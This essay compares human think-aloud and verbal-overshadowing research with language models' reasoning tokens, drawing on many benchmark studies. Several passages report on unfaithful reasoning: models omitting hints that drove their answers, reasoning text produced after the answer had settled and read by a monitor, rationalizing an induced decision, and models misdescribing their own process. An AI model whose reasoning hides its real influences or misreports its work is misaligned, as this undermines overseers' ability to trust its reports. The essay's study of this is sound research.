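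## What think-aloud studies show, and whether it holds for models

Psychologists can study how people solve problems by asking them to talk while they work. The record of what they say is called a think-aloud protocol. It is good evidence about silent thinking only if talking doesn't change the thinking, so researchers have compared people who talk during a task with people who do it silently. That comparison is hard to make for language models, because a standard model can't work through a long chain of dependent steps without writing reasoning tokens.

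### Which thoughts people can put into words

Behaviourism had left psychologists suspicious of people's accounts of their own minds. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that this was inconsistent, since the same psychologists accepted a participant's "yes" or final answer as data but dismissed what she said while working towards that answer. They proposed a theory of which reports to trust.

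According to the theory, a person can say aloud whatever information she is attending to, which is held in short-term memory (roughly the same as working memory). She can also report some of what she attended to earlier, if it is still in short-term memory or has been stored in long-term memory. She can't report anything that was never in short-term memory.

Ericsson and Simon give the example of multiplying 17 by 45 in one's head. Both numbers pass through short-term memory, as do the first partial product, 315, and the answer, 765. But when someone adds 3 and 4, the 7 comes to mind and she has nothing to report about how. The same is true when she recognises a familiar pattern, which may take less than a tenth of a second, or uses any skill she has practised until it is automatic.

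Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalization. At Level 1, a person voices something that is already in words, such as a partial result in a sum. At Level 2, she finds words for something that wasn't verbal, such as an image. At Level 3, she has to process her thoughts further before she can speak. She may have to select some of them, as when researchers ask a driver to report every traffic hazard she sees, or work out something new, as when they ask for the reasons for her actions.

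Levels 1 and 2 should leave the course of thought unchanged, because the next thought depends on what people are attending to, and naming that adds nothing to it. Level 2 should slow them down slightly, because finding words takes time, and they may leave some things unsaid when the task is demanding. Level 3 should change their thinking, because people who have to give reasons must think about reasons, which they might not otherwise have done.

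Researchers therefore have to stop participants from explaining themselves. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, recommend practice on simple tasks such as multiplying 24 by 36. A participant who has learned to think aloud without explaining says things like "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty". Anyone who knows the problem can follow these fragments, which would otherwise be close to nonsense. Four times 6 is 24, so she carries the 2. Two times 6 plus 2 is 14, which makes 144, and 24 times 30 is 720. Ericsson and Simon compare such fragments with Vygotsky's account of inner speech, and add that protocols omit much of the knowledge and processing behind a performance. Researchers have to work out the possible routes to the solution, then see which of them the fragments fit.

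### Talking and explaining

*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did the same task silently. For plain thinking aloud, the correlation between speaking and performance was −0.03, so speaking accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in performance. The result held after adjusting for the type of task, including whether it was mainly visual. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who worked silently. Both kinds of speaking tended to make people slower.

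These are the results the theory predicted, though Ericsson was testing his own theory. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, accept the average but describe an exception. In one study, older adults who thought aloud during Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of visual patterns, gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points, while younger adults did not benefit. Talking made no difference to mental multiplication, memory for pairs of words or comparing drawings of cubes. The researchers suspected that it helped older people ignore irrelevant information, but found no evidence for this. So an average close to zero can hide tasks and groups for which talking matters. It also doesn't show that protocols are complete, because someone can solve as many problems as usual while mentioning only half of what she thought.

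Even a short question can change how people perform if it makes them think about something new. In one of Double and Birney's experiments, participants rated how confident they were in each answer on Raven's Matrices. This improved the scores of people who were confident in their reasoning and lowered the scores of people who weren't. The effect was weaker when the question said "likely" instead of "confident", which suggests the word "confident" reminded people of what they already believed about themselves.

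Teachers can use the Level 3 effect deliberately. Ericsson and Simon cite a 1989 study in which Michelene Chi and colleagues found that the best students explained worked examples to themselves more than others did. That might only reflect good students' habits, but in 1994 Chi and colleagues prompted some students to explain a text to themselves as they studied it, and these students remembered and understood more than a control group.

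Bisra, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing Self-Explanation*, combined 69 such comparisons from 64 research reports and found an average gain of 0.55 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who received prompts did better than about 71 per cent of those who did not. The prompts don't always work, and in some studies they made learning worse.

Ericsson and Simon think that explaining helps because a listener needs more than fragments. The speaker has to spell out a compressed thought in steps, notice what doesn't make sense and correct it. She may also choose a more orderly method because it is easier to describe.

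### What would count as a silent model

In people, thinking aloud leaves accuracy unchanged because the thought is already in short-term memory and would be there even if the person said nothing.

The second question is whether models have this mechanism, which depends on what counts as silence for a model. If silence means hiding the reasoning tokens from the user, accuracy doesn't change, because the program computes the same tokens but doesn't display them. This null result is trivial, and it is not evidence about whether the tokens match some separate thought.

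Stopping a model from writing reasoning tokens usually has a different effect from having a person think silently, because the model may lose a number it doesn't write down, while a person who stops muttering "one forty four" still remembers it. Many comparisons of models with and without written steps show that writing the steps improves accuracy, whereas thinking aloud does not make people more accurate.

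Reasoning tokens resemble Level 3 verbalization in that both improve performance, but they do so in different ways. Explaining helps people attend to things they would have ignored, while reasoning tokens give a model more forward passes and somewhere to keep results. The gain from self-explanation is also mostly in learning, which shows up when students take a test later, while a model normally learns nothing lasting from the text it writes.

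Models also seem poor at imitating the way people think aloud. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared learners' remarks as they worked through problems in a tutoring program with a model's continuations of those remarks. Its subtitle describes the models as "overly coherent, verbose, and confident". A model trained on writing for other people would be expected to have these faults, and Ericsson and Simon's practice tasks are meant to remove the same faults from human speech.

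*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) collected 1,346 records of people thinking aloud about 30 problems that require no special knowledge. The median record had 326 words, and 507 of the solutions were correct. Researchers can compare these records with models' texts on the same problems, but they cannot tell from the records whether speaking made a difference, because everyone spoke.

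### Answers settled before the text

The claim that models have no thought apart from their tokens may not hold for easy questions, where a single forward pass could be enough to settle the answer. The reasoning text that follows would then do little to produce it, and leaving the text out would matter about as little as a person thinking silently instead of aloud.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this on two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions that often take several steps. They estimated the model's final answer in three ways at many points in each reasoning text.

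The first method used a probe, a small program trained to predict from the model's internal vectors which option it would eventually choose. The second cut the text off and made the model answer at once. The third gave the text so far to another model, called a monitor, which judged whether it had indicated an answer yet. If the first two methods can identify the final answer long before the monitor can, the model has an answer that its text doesn't reveal.

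On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the early cut-off were accurate early in the text, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started close to chance and improved together, most clearly with R1. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how quickly each method's accuracy rose. A score near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model arrived at it.

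| Model and questions | Mismatch between probe and monitor | Mismatch between cut-off and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

How much of the text is for show depends on the model as well as the difficulty of the question. The difference between easy and hard questions is much sharper for R1 than for GPT-OSS. Probes could read the full R1's answers earlier in the text than those of small models, presumably because the small models were less likely to have the answer at the start.

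Boppana and colleagues then used the probe to stop the model once it was confident enough. This saved up to 80 per cent of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy, so most of the text on the easy questions was unnecessary. But phrases in which the model changed its mind or seemed to realise something appeared almost only in responses where the probe's estimate also shifted a lot. These phrases can therefore reflect a real change in the model's prediction, although the two did not reliably happen at the same moment.

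The reply is therefore right about easy questions, but it does not show that the human finding holds for models in general. People who think aloud about problems with many steps do as well as people who work in silence, because the silent group goes through the same steps. A model does about as well without its text only when one or a few passes can replace that text. The text also looks different on easy questions. Someone thinking aloud while naming the capital of France just says "Paris", whereas R1 can write several paragraphs after its answer has settled, and these do not report computation still in progress.

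Editing is a more direct test than cutting. Researchers change a detail in the reasoning text and see whether the model's answer changes with it. In the library problem from the discussion of shortened text, the branches end up with 220 books each. If someone changes 846 to 853 in the first step, a model that relies on the written number should continue with 595 and 85 and answer 221. If it still answers 220, it may have ignored the text. Levy and colleagues cite studies in which models did disregard details they had written. But a model may also answer 220 because it detected that 47 times 18 isn't 853 and corrected the mistake, which means it did use the text. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look at what the model writes next.

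### Decisions about using a tool

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim, that a model decides before it writes anything. They studied two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, as the models decided whether to use a tool, such as a search program, or reply without one. Before the first reasoning token, a probe predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and test. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher rating to a random case where the model used a tool than to one where it did not, so guessing would give 0.5. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80 per cent of the time. In between, its accuracy dropped, most visibly about 5 per cent of the way into the text.

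They then tried to change the decision. They averaged the models' vectors over the cases with a tool and over those without, and took the difference:

v = (average vector before a tool call) − (average vector before a reply without a tool)

The researchers added a multiple of the vector v to the model's vectors to push it towards using a tool, or subtracted it to push it away. At the strongest setting, this reversed 11 to 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

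In one example, a user asks the model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without the push, Qwen3-4B writes that it can't play music. With the push, it writes that the user may want the song and that the function is for volume, concludes that the correct action is to set the volume to 100, and does so. The model's text gave reasons for a decision that the researchers had caused, which Esakkiraja and colleagues describe as rationalizing.

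But they kept adding the vector while the model wrote its reasoning, so the reversals show that this direction affects decisions, but not that the decision was complete before the text began. Qwen3-4B's decisions were easier to reverse when it wrote reasoning tokens than when it didn't. If the text had only commented on a finished decision, writing it would probably have made little difference.

An early probe can also score high because of the question alone. A request to play music with no music player available will usually end without a tool call, and a probe may learn to recognise such requests. *Why2Speak* (2026) checked for this in a model that decides whether to act or abstain. It compared only cases from the same family, and scored a second probe that had only the text, which reached 0.631. A probe on the model's vectors was not reliably better than the text-only probe a quarter,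 half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, with scores from 0.64 to 0.68. At the end of the reasoning it reached 0.976, so this model's decision seems to have formed late.

*Why2Speak* also describes a weakness of late probes. When the probe is applied, the model has already written its reasons, so its vectors may contain them simply because it has read them back. A match between those vectors and the text is therefore not evidence that the vectors contained the reasons at the start.

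Predicting whether a model will succeed is different from predicting its answer. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that vectors from the first few reasoning tokens predict whether the model will answer correctly, even among problems of similar difficulty. Similarly, a maths teacher can sometimes tell from a student's first line that the student will solve the problem, although the student doesn't yet know the answer.

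### Wrong explanations of one's own behaviour

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published what became the best-known case against trusting people's reports of why they acted as they did. They asked people for such reports in various experiments. According to Ericsson and Simon's summary, the participants were no better than outside observers at identifying what had influenced them. In one study, Nisbett and Wilson asked people how they would have reacted to a story without some of its passages. Researchers can check such answers by giving the shortened story to other readers.

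Ericsson and Simon do not dispute these results, but they think the questions asked about something that participants had never attended to. Someone who didn't notice an influence has no memory of it, so she infers a plausible cause from what she knows about people in general, which an observer can do just as well. A question such as "How did you do these tasks?" also invites inference, and the reply may describe how one ought to do them. A participant who mentions a subgoal without being asked gives much stronger evidence that she used it than one who says "yes" when a researcher asks about it, because people can say "yes" without remembering anything.

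Something similar happens when a model explains an answer it has already given. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had done a sum by the method taught in school, although it had used another. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* describes how Google's Gemini 1.5 wrote a short poem about elephants and then said that its process had included reading the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. The paper counts a report as introspective only if the internal state it describes helped cause the report. Gemini more likely gave this report because many human writers describe their work this way.

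The same paper describes a report that meets this condition. Gemini 1.0 had to judge whether its sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens, was high or low. It judged its earlier replies to be consistent and unsurprising, and correctly concluded that the temperature was low. The temperature had affected the replies, which in turn affected the report. But anyone else reading those replies could have reached the same conclusion, and Nisbett and Wilson's participants seem to have explained themselves in the same way, through inferences an observer could also have made.

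### Hints that models don't mention

Reasoning text comes before the answer, so it can't be an explanation after the fact, but it can still omit something that influenced the answer. To test for this, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert prefers option C. If the model switches to C with the hint, and its reasoning text supports C without mentioning the expert, the text has left out a cause of the answer. Esakkiraja and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and others in which models relied on hidden cues that their explanations didn't mention. Levy and colleagues list six studies from 2023 to 2025 in which reasoning text omitted something that had affected the answer.

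How often this happens depends on how one counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model switches to the hinted option on 100 questions and mentions the hint on 30 of them. If random sampling would have produced 10 of those switches anyway, the hint caused only about 90, and the model mentioned it in about a third of those. Counting every question on which the hint appeared would give a far lower rate, since the model ignored the hint on many of them and had no reason to mention it. The rate also depends on the hint and on how developers trained the model, so a figure for a 2023 model is a poor guide to a 2026 model.

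The failure looks like the one Nisbett and Wilson found, but it has a different cause. Their participants left out an influence because they had not noticed it. A model's hint is in the prompt, which is available to every forward pass, so the reasoning tokens don't have to repeat "the expert said C", just as the shortened library solution didn't have to repeat that the objects were books. Training that rewards only correct answers also doesn't reward the model for mentioning the hint.

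This suggests that a model can easily leave out an influence it can process in one pass, such as a preferred option or the order of the choices. It can't easily leave out a long calculation, because it needs the results in the text. This fits the experiments in which models mostly failed to hide something from a monitor when the task required written reasoning.

The other difference is that a model's stated reasons can affect what it does next, even when they leave something out. A shopper who wrongly says that she chose a jacket for its colour has already chosen it, so deleting the remark wouldn't change what she bought. People who explain themselves during a task are an exception, because the explanation can affect what they do next, as it normally can for a model. Once Qwen3-4B had written that the user might want the song and that the function was for volume, those words became part of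 the input for every later step. They were a poor account of why the model was leaning towards the tool, but they may still have helped to produce the tool call.

One could test this by giving the text that Qwen3-4B wrote under the push to an unmodified copy of the model and letting it finish. If the copy also set the volume to 100, the text alone would have been enough to produce that decision. If it wrote that it couldn't play music, the decision would have depended on the push.

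## Tasks where putting thoughts into words does harm

Thinking aloud makes little difference to how well people do on most tasks, but there are exceptions. For example, people who describe a face may then find it harder to recognise, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. If reasoning text harmed language models on the same tasks, decades of research on people could help developers predict when to switch reasoning off.

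### Describing a bank robber

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, showed people a 30-second video of a bank robbery and then gave them an unrelated task for 20 minutes. Some participants spent the next five minutes writing a description of the robber's face, while the others did something else. Everyone then tried to pick him out from eight faces that fit similar descriptions. Thirty-eight per cent of those who had described him succeeded, compared with 64 per cent of the others. Describing a colour also made it harder to recognise, but describing something easy to put into words, such as a spoken statement, did no harm.

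Later estimates were lower. Chin and Schooler (2008) report in *Why do words hurt?* that a 2001 analysis of earlier studies found a small but reliable effect, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.12 between describing a face and failing to recognise it. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) then repeated the experiment in many laboratories for their *Registered Replication Report*, fixing their method before they collected any data.

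The replication had two versions, which differed only in the order of the tasks. When participants described the robber straight after the video and then did the 20-minute task, they were 4 percentage points less likely to identify him than people who had not described him. When they did the 20-minute task first and wrote the description just before the lineup, as in the original experiment, the gap was 16 points. The effect is therefore real, but it is about three fifths of its original size and nearly disappears with a small change in the procedure.

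### Why describing a face might do harm

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler's own explanation was that describing a face interferes with the visual memory of it. Few people can describe a face precisely, so the description is vague or partly wrong, and people later confuse it with what they saw. An experiment with wine supports this. Participants tasted a wine, in some cases described it, and then had to pick it out from several others. Describing the wine impaired recognition only in people who drank wine but had no training in it. Experts have words for what they taste, and people who don't drink wine presumably notice little that needs words.

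The visual memory seems to survive the description. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino cite another of the 1990 experiments, in which describing the face did less harm when participants had little time to choose. The researchers had predicted this because they thought the visual memory comes to mind before the verbal one.

Two findings are hard to reconcile with this explanation. First, in many studies, people who wrote better descriptions were no better at recognising the face. Second, describing one face can make people worse at recognising others. In one experiment, participants saw 13 faces and described only the last, but they also had more trouble recognising the first 12. Their description of the thirteenth face could not have replaced their memories of the others.

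This suggests that describing something changes how people look at whatever comes next. We recognise a face mostly as a whole, but a description lists its features, and people may continue to think feature by feature during the lineup. Researchers produced a similar effect without descriptions by showing people large letters made of small ones, such as an S made of js. Participants who named the small letters were worse than a control group at identifying the robber, and those who named the large letters were better. In other experiments, listening to music or working on a maze after the description removed the harm, perhaps because people had time to return to their normal way of looking.

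The results from the two timings tested in 2014 fit this account, since the version with the smaller effect had the 20-minute task between the description and the lineup. But people in that version also gave their descriptions while their memory was fresher, which might have made the descriptions better. Chin and Schooler, who favour the idea of a shift in processing, acknowledge that surprisingly little research has measured the shift directly.

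Describing a face may also do harm because people who struggle to do it become more cautious. Many lineups allow participants to answer that the robber isn't there. In a 2004 study, people who had described him gave this answer more often, which made them less accurate when he was in the lineup and more accurate when he wasn't. When they had to choose someone, describing him did no harm. But other experiments have found harm even when participants had to choose, so caution can't be the whole explanation. Chin and Schooler expect different causes to matter in different situations. A later review, *When do words hurt?*, also argues for several processes and reports that changing the final memory test can weaken or even reverse the effect.

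### Insight problems

Some problems seem to need a new way of looking at them more than a series of steps. For example, a man offers a museum a coin marked "544 BC", and the curator knows at once that it is a fake, because nobody alive then could have known to count years back from the birth of Christ. In 1993, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks asked people to talk through their thoughts while they solved insight problems like this and ordinary analytic problems. Talking made them worse at the insight problems but not at the analytic ones.

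This is what one would expect if words encourage people to think in small, concrete steps. Chin and Schooler cite an experiment that found a similar pattern without asking anyone to talk. People who had imagined their lives a year ahead solved more insight problems but did worse on logic puzzles than people who had imagined the next day.

Later work casts doubt on whether insight explains the harm found in 1993. Many insight problems also require people to picture an arrangement of objects. In 2010, the psychologist Ken Gilhooly and colleagues tested both insight problems and ordinary problems, some mainly verbal and some mainly spatial. Talking did more harm on the spatial problems than on the verbal ones, and no more harm on insight problems than on ordinary ones. In 2004, Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg had found no harm when people talked through a classic insight problem about fixing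 a candle to a wall. The harm in the 1993 study may therefore have come from putting pictures into words, as it does with faces.

The closest test in models uses trick questions. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended reasoning helped on some types, such as working out what a speaker meant, and hurt on others, such as questions that invite a naive mistake about physics. *BrainBench* attributes the harm to the model's first answer sometimes being right and long reasoning giving it more chances to abandon that answer. These questions only loosely resemble insight problems, so the original human finding has not been tested directly in models.

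### Six tasks for language models

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, chose six tasks on which people do worse when they think in words. They compared models that answered directly with models told to reason first. They expected reasoning text to do harm on three of the tasks, because models would share the limits of language. They thought harm less likely on the other three, because people's difficulties there come from something models don't share.

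In one task, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules and had to decide whether a new string followed them too. Half of the new strings did, and the others had one wrong letter. People can often do this without being able to explain how, and those asked to put their knowledge into words did worse. Psychologists call this implicit learning, though *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?* (2019) notes that some doubt that it exists.

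In the face task, the model saw a picture of a person and had to find the same person among five faces. The researchers had generated all five from the same description of age, sex, ethnicity, hair and eyes, so the model could not use that description to tell them apart.

The third task was to learn to sort ten vehicles into two classes, with feedback after every guess. One feature, such as suitability for a warm climate, matched the class for eight of them. Only the licence plates identified every vehicle. In the human version, people who had to explain the classes learned more slowly because they looked for a general rule.

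Three models were tested on all three tasks. Each cell shows the result without reasoning text, then the result with it.

| Model | Letter strings (per cent right) | Faces (per cent right) | Vehicles (rounds needed to learn them) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5, then 64.4 | 64.0, then 51.2 | 2.9, then 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7, then 62.7 | 44.0, then 29.6 | 2.4, then 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9, then 67.7 | 97.8, then 94.8 | 2.3, then 6.4 |

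Guessing would give 50 per cent on the letter strings and 20 per cent on the faces. The small rise for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the letter strings was not reliable. All six models tested on the faces did worse with reasoning text, though one model's drop was too small to be reliable.

The largest drop that Liu and colleagues report is for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It got 57.7 per cent of a sample of the letter strings right, while GPT-4o without reasoning got 94 per cent of the same strings right. The researchers could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so they compared it with a different model, which makes this 36-point gap weaker evidence than GPT-4o's own drop of 23 points.

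### Where models escaped the harm

Results were mixed on the other three tasks. People who have to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of such statements rose from 53.2 to 93.9 per cent when it reasoned first. But Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which were the most accurate on that set without reasoning after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got slightly worse. Liu and colleagues point out that the human study deliberately recruited people without training in logic, whereas models have learned from many logic puzzles.

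In one spatial task, people see a glass of water and an empty glass of a different shape, and judge how full the second must be for the water to reach the rim of both at the same tilt. They do better when they imagine tilting the glasses than when they reason in words. Models scored between 31 and 42 per cent on a four-option version, with or without reasoning text, and none of the differences was reliable. Liu and colleagues suggest that because models have never tilted a glass, they had no useful simulation for words to disturb.

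The last task was to choose the best of four apartments from a long list of facts. In a 2004 study, people saw 48 facts for four seconds each, and those who then deliberated made worse choices than those who did something else. The models were given more than six times as many facts, but these stayed in their input. When the best apartment was well ahead of the rest, writing out its reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 81 to 95 per cent. Llama 3.1 70B got much worse, but mainly because it often failed to give an answer after reasoning.

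The psychological literature was a useful guide to where reasoning text might do harm. Liu and colleagues checked this against 378 comparisons from an earlier survey of reasoning text. They drew 50 of these at random 100,000 times, and no draw had as large an average drop in performance as their own 50 comparisons. Their 50 came from only six tasks, but the check treats them as independent, so it probably overstates how reliable the guide is.

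### Newer models and pictures

Studies with newer models have mostly used other tasks. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (Zhu, Su and Liu, 2026) tested how well five openly available models identified types of aircraft, flower, car and pet from photographs. Writing out reasoning lowered the models' average scores by 2 to 6 points but raised all five models' scores on pets by 2 to 10 points, so the harm depends on what is in the picture. The researchers also trained a small model to write reasoning texts of set lengths, and its accuracy was lower when the texts were longer. The longest were only 60 to 80 characters, so this experiment can't show what happens with a page of reasoning.

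*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) explains how a short text can do harm while the picture is still available. Zhang asked 15 open models which of two overlapping shapes was in front. The models were often correct when they answered immediately, but after writing a false sentence such as "the hexagon is on top", they gave the answer that matched the sentence.

Zhang then made pairs of pictures that differed only in which shape was in front. When models answered directly, swapping the picture moved the best model's answers by 76.5 points on a scale where 100 means the answer always follows the picture. When he gave the models their own reasoning text, with its conclusion removed, and swapped the picture, the answers of his seven main models moved by only 2 to 9 points. The content of the reasoning caused this drop, since filler text of the same length did little harm when it came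 in a separate turn, and showing the picture again after the reasoning hardly helped.

Reasoning text also did some good. Writing out their reasoning made all 13 open models that Zhang tested for this effect rely less on a crude rule that whatever is lower in the picture is closer. Models that had relied on this rule often became more accurate on pictures where it gave the wrong answer, while models that had already read the overlap correctly tended to get worse.

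Six leading commercial models did not lose accuracy when they wrote reasoning text. When Zhang replaced the picture that a correct sentence described, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the new picture. Three others, which he ran with their reasoning switched off, followed the sentence, as the open models did. These results show that a model can write a description and still check it against the picture, but they don't prove that reasoning made the difference, since the companies also trained these models differently.

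Reasoning text doesn't always do harm when a task involves images. In *VisRes Bench* (2025), which tests whether models can work out patterns and relations in images, switching on reasoning improved the results of every model tested. Without it, several open models did little better than guessing. These tasks need several steps, and reasoning tokens also help with multi-step tasks in text.

There is some evidence that reasoning text harms performance on text tasks that depend on individual letters. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, given one example to learn from, scored 90 per cent without reasoning and 82 per cent with it. Google's Gemma 4 31B did about equally well either way. DeepSeek-R1-32B, which always reasons, scored over 99 per cent on two of the tasks. Reasoning text can therefore still do harm in models of 2026, but the effect varies with the model and the task. None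 of these studies shows how current models would do on Liu and colleagues' letter strings.

### Applying the transfer test

The transfer test gives different results for Liu and colleagues' six tasks.

| Task | Likely cause of the harm in people | Whether models share the cause | Effect of reasoning text on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings | Words capture only a few of many weak patterns | Possibly | Worse in most |
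| Faces | A description competes with a visual memory, or draws attention to single features | In part | Worse in all six, usually by a clear margin |
| Vehicles with exceptions | Explaining favours a general rule | Probably | Slower learning |
| Contradictory statements | Explaining away the conflict hides it from people untrained in logic | Mostly not | Large gains in some, small losses in others |
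| Tilted glasses | Words replace an imagined movement | Probably not | No reliable change |
| Apartments | People can't keep all the facts in mind | No | Mostly better |

The face task needs the most explanation, because a standard model has no memory of the face that could fade. The picture stays in its input, and every forward pass can use it again. Liu and colleagues also left out the delay between seeing the face and choosing it, so they tested matching, not memory. Models still did worse when they reasoned in words. Zhang's picture swaps suggest this happened because, once a model had written a sentence about the picture, that sentence largely determined its answer, even though the picture was still available.

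This resembles the idea that a verbal memory competes with a visual one. Zhang found that when Qwen3-VL-8B wrote a false sentence, its internal vectors could still contain the correct order of the shapes, much as people's visual memory seems to survive their descriptions. Models can also have visual information that they can't put into words. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) describes an experiment in which models that both read and draw pictures learned invented names for colours, shapes and other properties. The models could draw new combinations correctly when given the names, but were poor at telling what the names meant.

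But the harm works differently in people and models. People who describe one face then have trouble recognising other faces, which the competition between a picture and its description can't explain. Their trouble can also pass after they spend a few minutes on a maze, while a model's sentence stays in its input unchanged until the program removes it.

Another test by Liu and colleagues also points to a difference between people and models. They gave GPT-4o an easier set in which the five faces had different descriptions, so a few words about hair and age should have been enough to identify the right one. In people, a description can help in such cases. GPT-4o scored 61 per cent without reasoning and 32 per cent with it, a larger drop than on the hard set. If the only problem were that words are too coarse for faces, GPT-4o should have done better with reasoning on this set.

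### Simple rules and weak cues

Liu and colleagues suggest that putting thoughts into words might hurt people and models for the same reason in the letter-string and vehicle tasks. Language expresses broad, simple rules well but complicated patterns and arbitrary exceptions poorly. Someone who has to give reasons will look for something she can state, even if her unstated impression was more accurate.

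Suppose that a rule predicts the right answer 70 per cent of the time. It fits in one sentence. Suppose there are also 21 separate cues, each of which is right only 60 per cent of the time. If the cues are independent and the answer goes to the majority of them, the chance of being right is

P(at least 11 of 21 cues are right) ≈ 0.83

Anyone who can combine the cues does much better than someone who uses the rule, but nobody would naturally explain an answer by listing 21 weak reasons. A similar problem may affect taste. In a 1991 experiment, people who listed and analysed their reasons for liking strawberry jams rated them less like experts did than people who simply tasted them.

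A forward pass can weigh many cues at once, because attention compares a new string with all the examples in parallel. Reasoning text has to list cues one at a time, and if the model learned from human explanations, they will probably be the kinds of cues people mention.

The vehicles are the best evidence that the reasoning text did harm only because GPT-4o used the wrong feature. With reasoning text, it got stuck at about eight correct vehicles out of ten, the score the general rule would give. When Liu and colleagues told it to ignore the other features and check each licence plate against earlier ones, it learned all ten by the second round, as fast as it did without reasoning.

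The evidence from the letter strings is less clear. A wrong letter tends to create pairs of neighbouring letters that never occur in the examples, so checking pairs is a good method. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to do this, its accuracy rose only from 64.4 to 68.4 per cent, far below its score without reasoning, so choosing the wrong rule can't be the whole problem. GPT-4o may have been bad at comparing dozens of letter pairs in writing, as some models are on other letter tasks. That would be a difficulty with spelling and copying, which has little to do with why people fail.

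Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested a wider version of the idea: if reasoning text disrupts whatever a model has picked up from the statistics of language, it should also weaken stereotypes, such as linking men's names with careers. They scored these associations from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Reasoning reduced the average score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 averaged 0.13, compared with 0.41 for its non-reasoning model GPT-4.1. Reasoning hardly changed the scores of Google's and Meta's models.

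The researchers then tested neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones. "Cause", for example, often comes before words like "damage". Reasoning did not weaken these associations. If reasoning generally shifted models from weak statistical cues to explicit rules, it should have weakened these associations as well as stereotypes. The drop in stereotypes therefore more likely comes from training that teaches some models to avoid prejudice when they reason.

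### Separating a shared cause from a shared symptom

To show that people and models fail for the same reason, researchers would have to predict which mistakes they make as well as how many. They could build letter strings or vehicles for which a simple rule and a combination of weak cues usually give the same answer but sometimes differ. People and models would answer directly, explain their reasoning first, or first write something irrelevant of the same length. If words favour simple rules in both, explaining should push both towards the rule's answer when the rule and the cues disagree, and do little harm otherwise. If models instead made more mistakes on long strings, whichever answer the rule gave, the more likely cause would be trouble with letters.

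Researchers would also need to test the rule itself. They could give each person and each model a written explanation stating a different simple rule, and see whether their mistakes changed to match it. This is easy with models, because researchers can edit the reasoning text directly. People might not believe an explanation someone else wrote, so researchers would need to teach them the rule first.

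For faces, the most useful change would be to have people and models describe an unrelated face before the lineup. The earlier experiments suggest that people would still get worse at picking out the right face. If a model got worse only after describing the face it had to find, the cause would be the content of its description rather than a general shift towards single features. The researchers could then put a maze between the description and the lineup for people, and a long unrelated passage for models. A person might recover even with her written description still in front of her. If a model recovered only after the researchers deleted its description, the two would have failed for different reasons, even if their scores had dropped equally.
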